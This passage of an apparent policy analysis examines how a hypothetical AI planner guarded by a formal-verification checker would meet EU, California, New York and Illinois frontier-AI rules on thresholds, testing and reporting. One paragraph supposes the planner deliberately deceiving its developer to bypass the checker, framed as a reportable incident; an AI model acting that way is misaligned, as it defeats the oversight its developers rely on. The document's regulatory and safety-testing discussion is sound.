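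If the developer signed the Code of Practice, it must still write capability tiers for the Code's four specified risks. Manipulation would probably be the hardest to address with a proof. C might plan thousands of persuasive messages without breaking any rule about physical safety, and a rule against manipulation would need a formal definition that covered such a plan. The developer could explain in its Model Report why the checker makes certain outcomes much less likely, but it would also have to include evaluations, some of them by outside testers.

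If the developer did not sign, it could argue that the checker achieves the same result as a listed safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. It would have to show this, for example by running the same attacks on C and on a conventional model with a filter. The checker could then replace the filter, but not the evaluation that Article 55 requires. Even if the AI Office accepted formal verification as a kind of evaluation, the proof would cover only the checked plans, not all the information the planner contains.

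### C's filings in the three states

The drafting history of SB 53 supports a developer that wants to describe a method other than testing. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required companies to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures they used to assess catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires them to describe how they approach a list of topics. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also dropped testing disclosure requirements from S.B. 1047.

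The legislature did keep thresholds for dangerous capabilities on the list. C's developer could write that it will treat the planner as dangerous if the planner, with the checker off, beats strong experts on virology questions or completes a realistic cyberattack. The developer could then promise to release the planner only behind the checker, and only after testers have made 10,000 independent attempts to produce a plan that breaks a rule and all of them have failed. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.03% for such attempts, at least for the kinds of attack the testers tried.

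The developer should avoid promising that no unsafe plan will ever leave the system. One software fault could break that promise and expose the developer to a penalty. A safer promise would cover specific actions, such as running the checker on every plan and shutting down the service if the checker fails.

The basic part of the transparency report is simple even for an unusual design, because none of the required items depends on how the model works. It covers the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also add summaries of its risk assessments. C's developer could describe the proof there, but it would also have to report the tests it promised in its framework.

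The regular summaries of internal use may reveal more. Engineers will sometimes run the planner without the checker to find faults or train a new version. The proof gives no protection during that work, so the developer would need ordinary controls such as restricted access and monitoring. If the planner deliberately deceived the company to bypass the checker, and this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, the event could be a reportable incident. The company would have to decide whether it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

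New York's law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Kodama and Chen take this to mean that New York frameworks must be more detailed than California's. C's developer would probably need to explain the safety rules, who can change them and how it tests the checker, though it could redact details that would help an attacker. To send its summaries of internal use less often than every three months, it would need New York's new office to agree to the schedule, whereas it would only have to notify California.

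Illinois requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which suits C because another computer can check a formal proof. A reader would still need an explanation of what the proof assumes. From 2028, the yearly auditor could compare the checker's records with the plans that customers received.

### Changing the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider national and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

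The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let companies know as early as possible whether the law applies to them. These aims may conflict. A capability test might measure the danger from A better than a compute figure, but A's developer could not know the result before training. A rule that counted all the compute in a product would be clearer, but outsiders would have to trust the company's records.

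The department can only recommend changes, which go to the legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, but lawmakers removed that power. Leaving changes to the legislature is slower, but it makes the law's scope more predictable for companies planning an expensive training run.

In New York, the new office can recommend changes in its yearly reports from 2028. The Illinois emergency management agency can do the same from 2029. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also gives New York's office power to make rules. The office might use that power to explain how to count compute for a system like A or B, but it probably could not replace the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute.

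The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the AI Act authorises. It can also revise its guidelines, including the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for modified ones. It has said that it may use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on what the Act means.

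In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors count which companies the law should cover among California's initial design choices. Unusual systems are a good test of their plan to gather evidence before writing later policies, because a company outside the law's definitions does not have to produce the evidence that would show whether those definitions are too narrow.

Developers of unusual systems can describe them to the Department of Technology during its yearly review. The department could then recommend two fairly simple additions to the law: a rule on when to add up the compute of models that work together, and a date on which duties begin for a model that crosses the threshold after release. Both would help the developers of systems like A and B without changing the 10^26 figure. They would not help C's developer, which already knows the law applies but needs an official who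 can judge its method.
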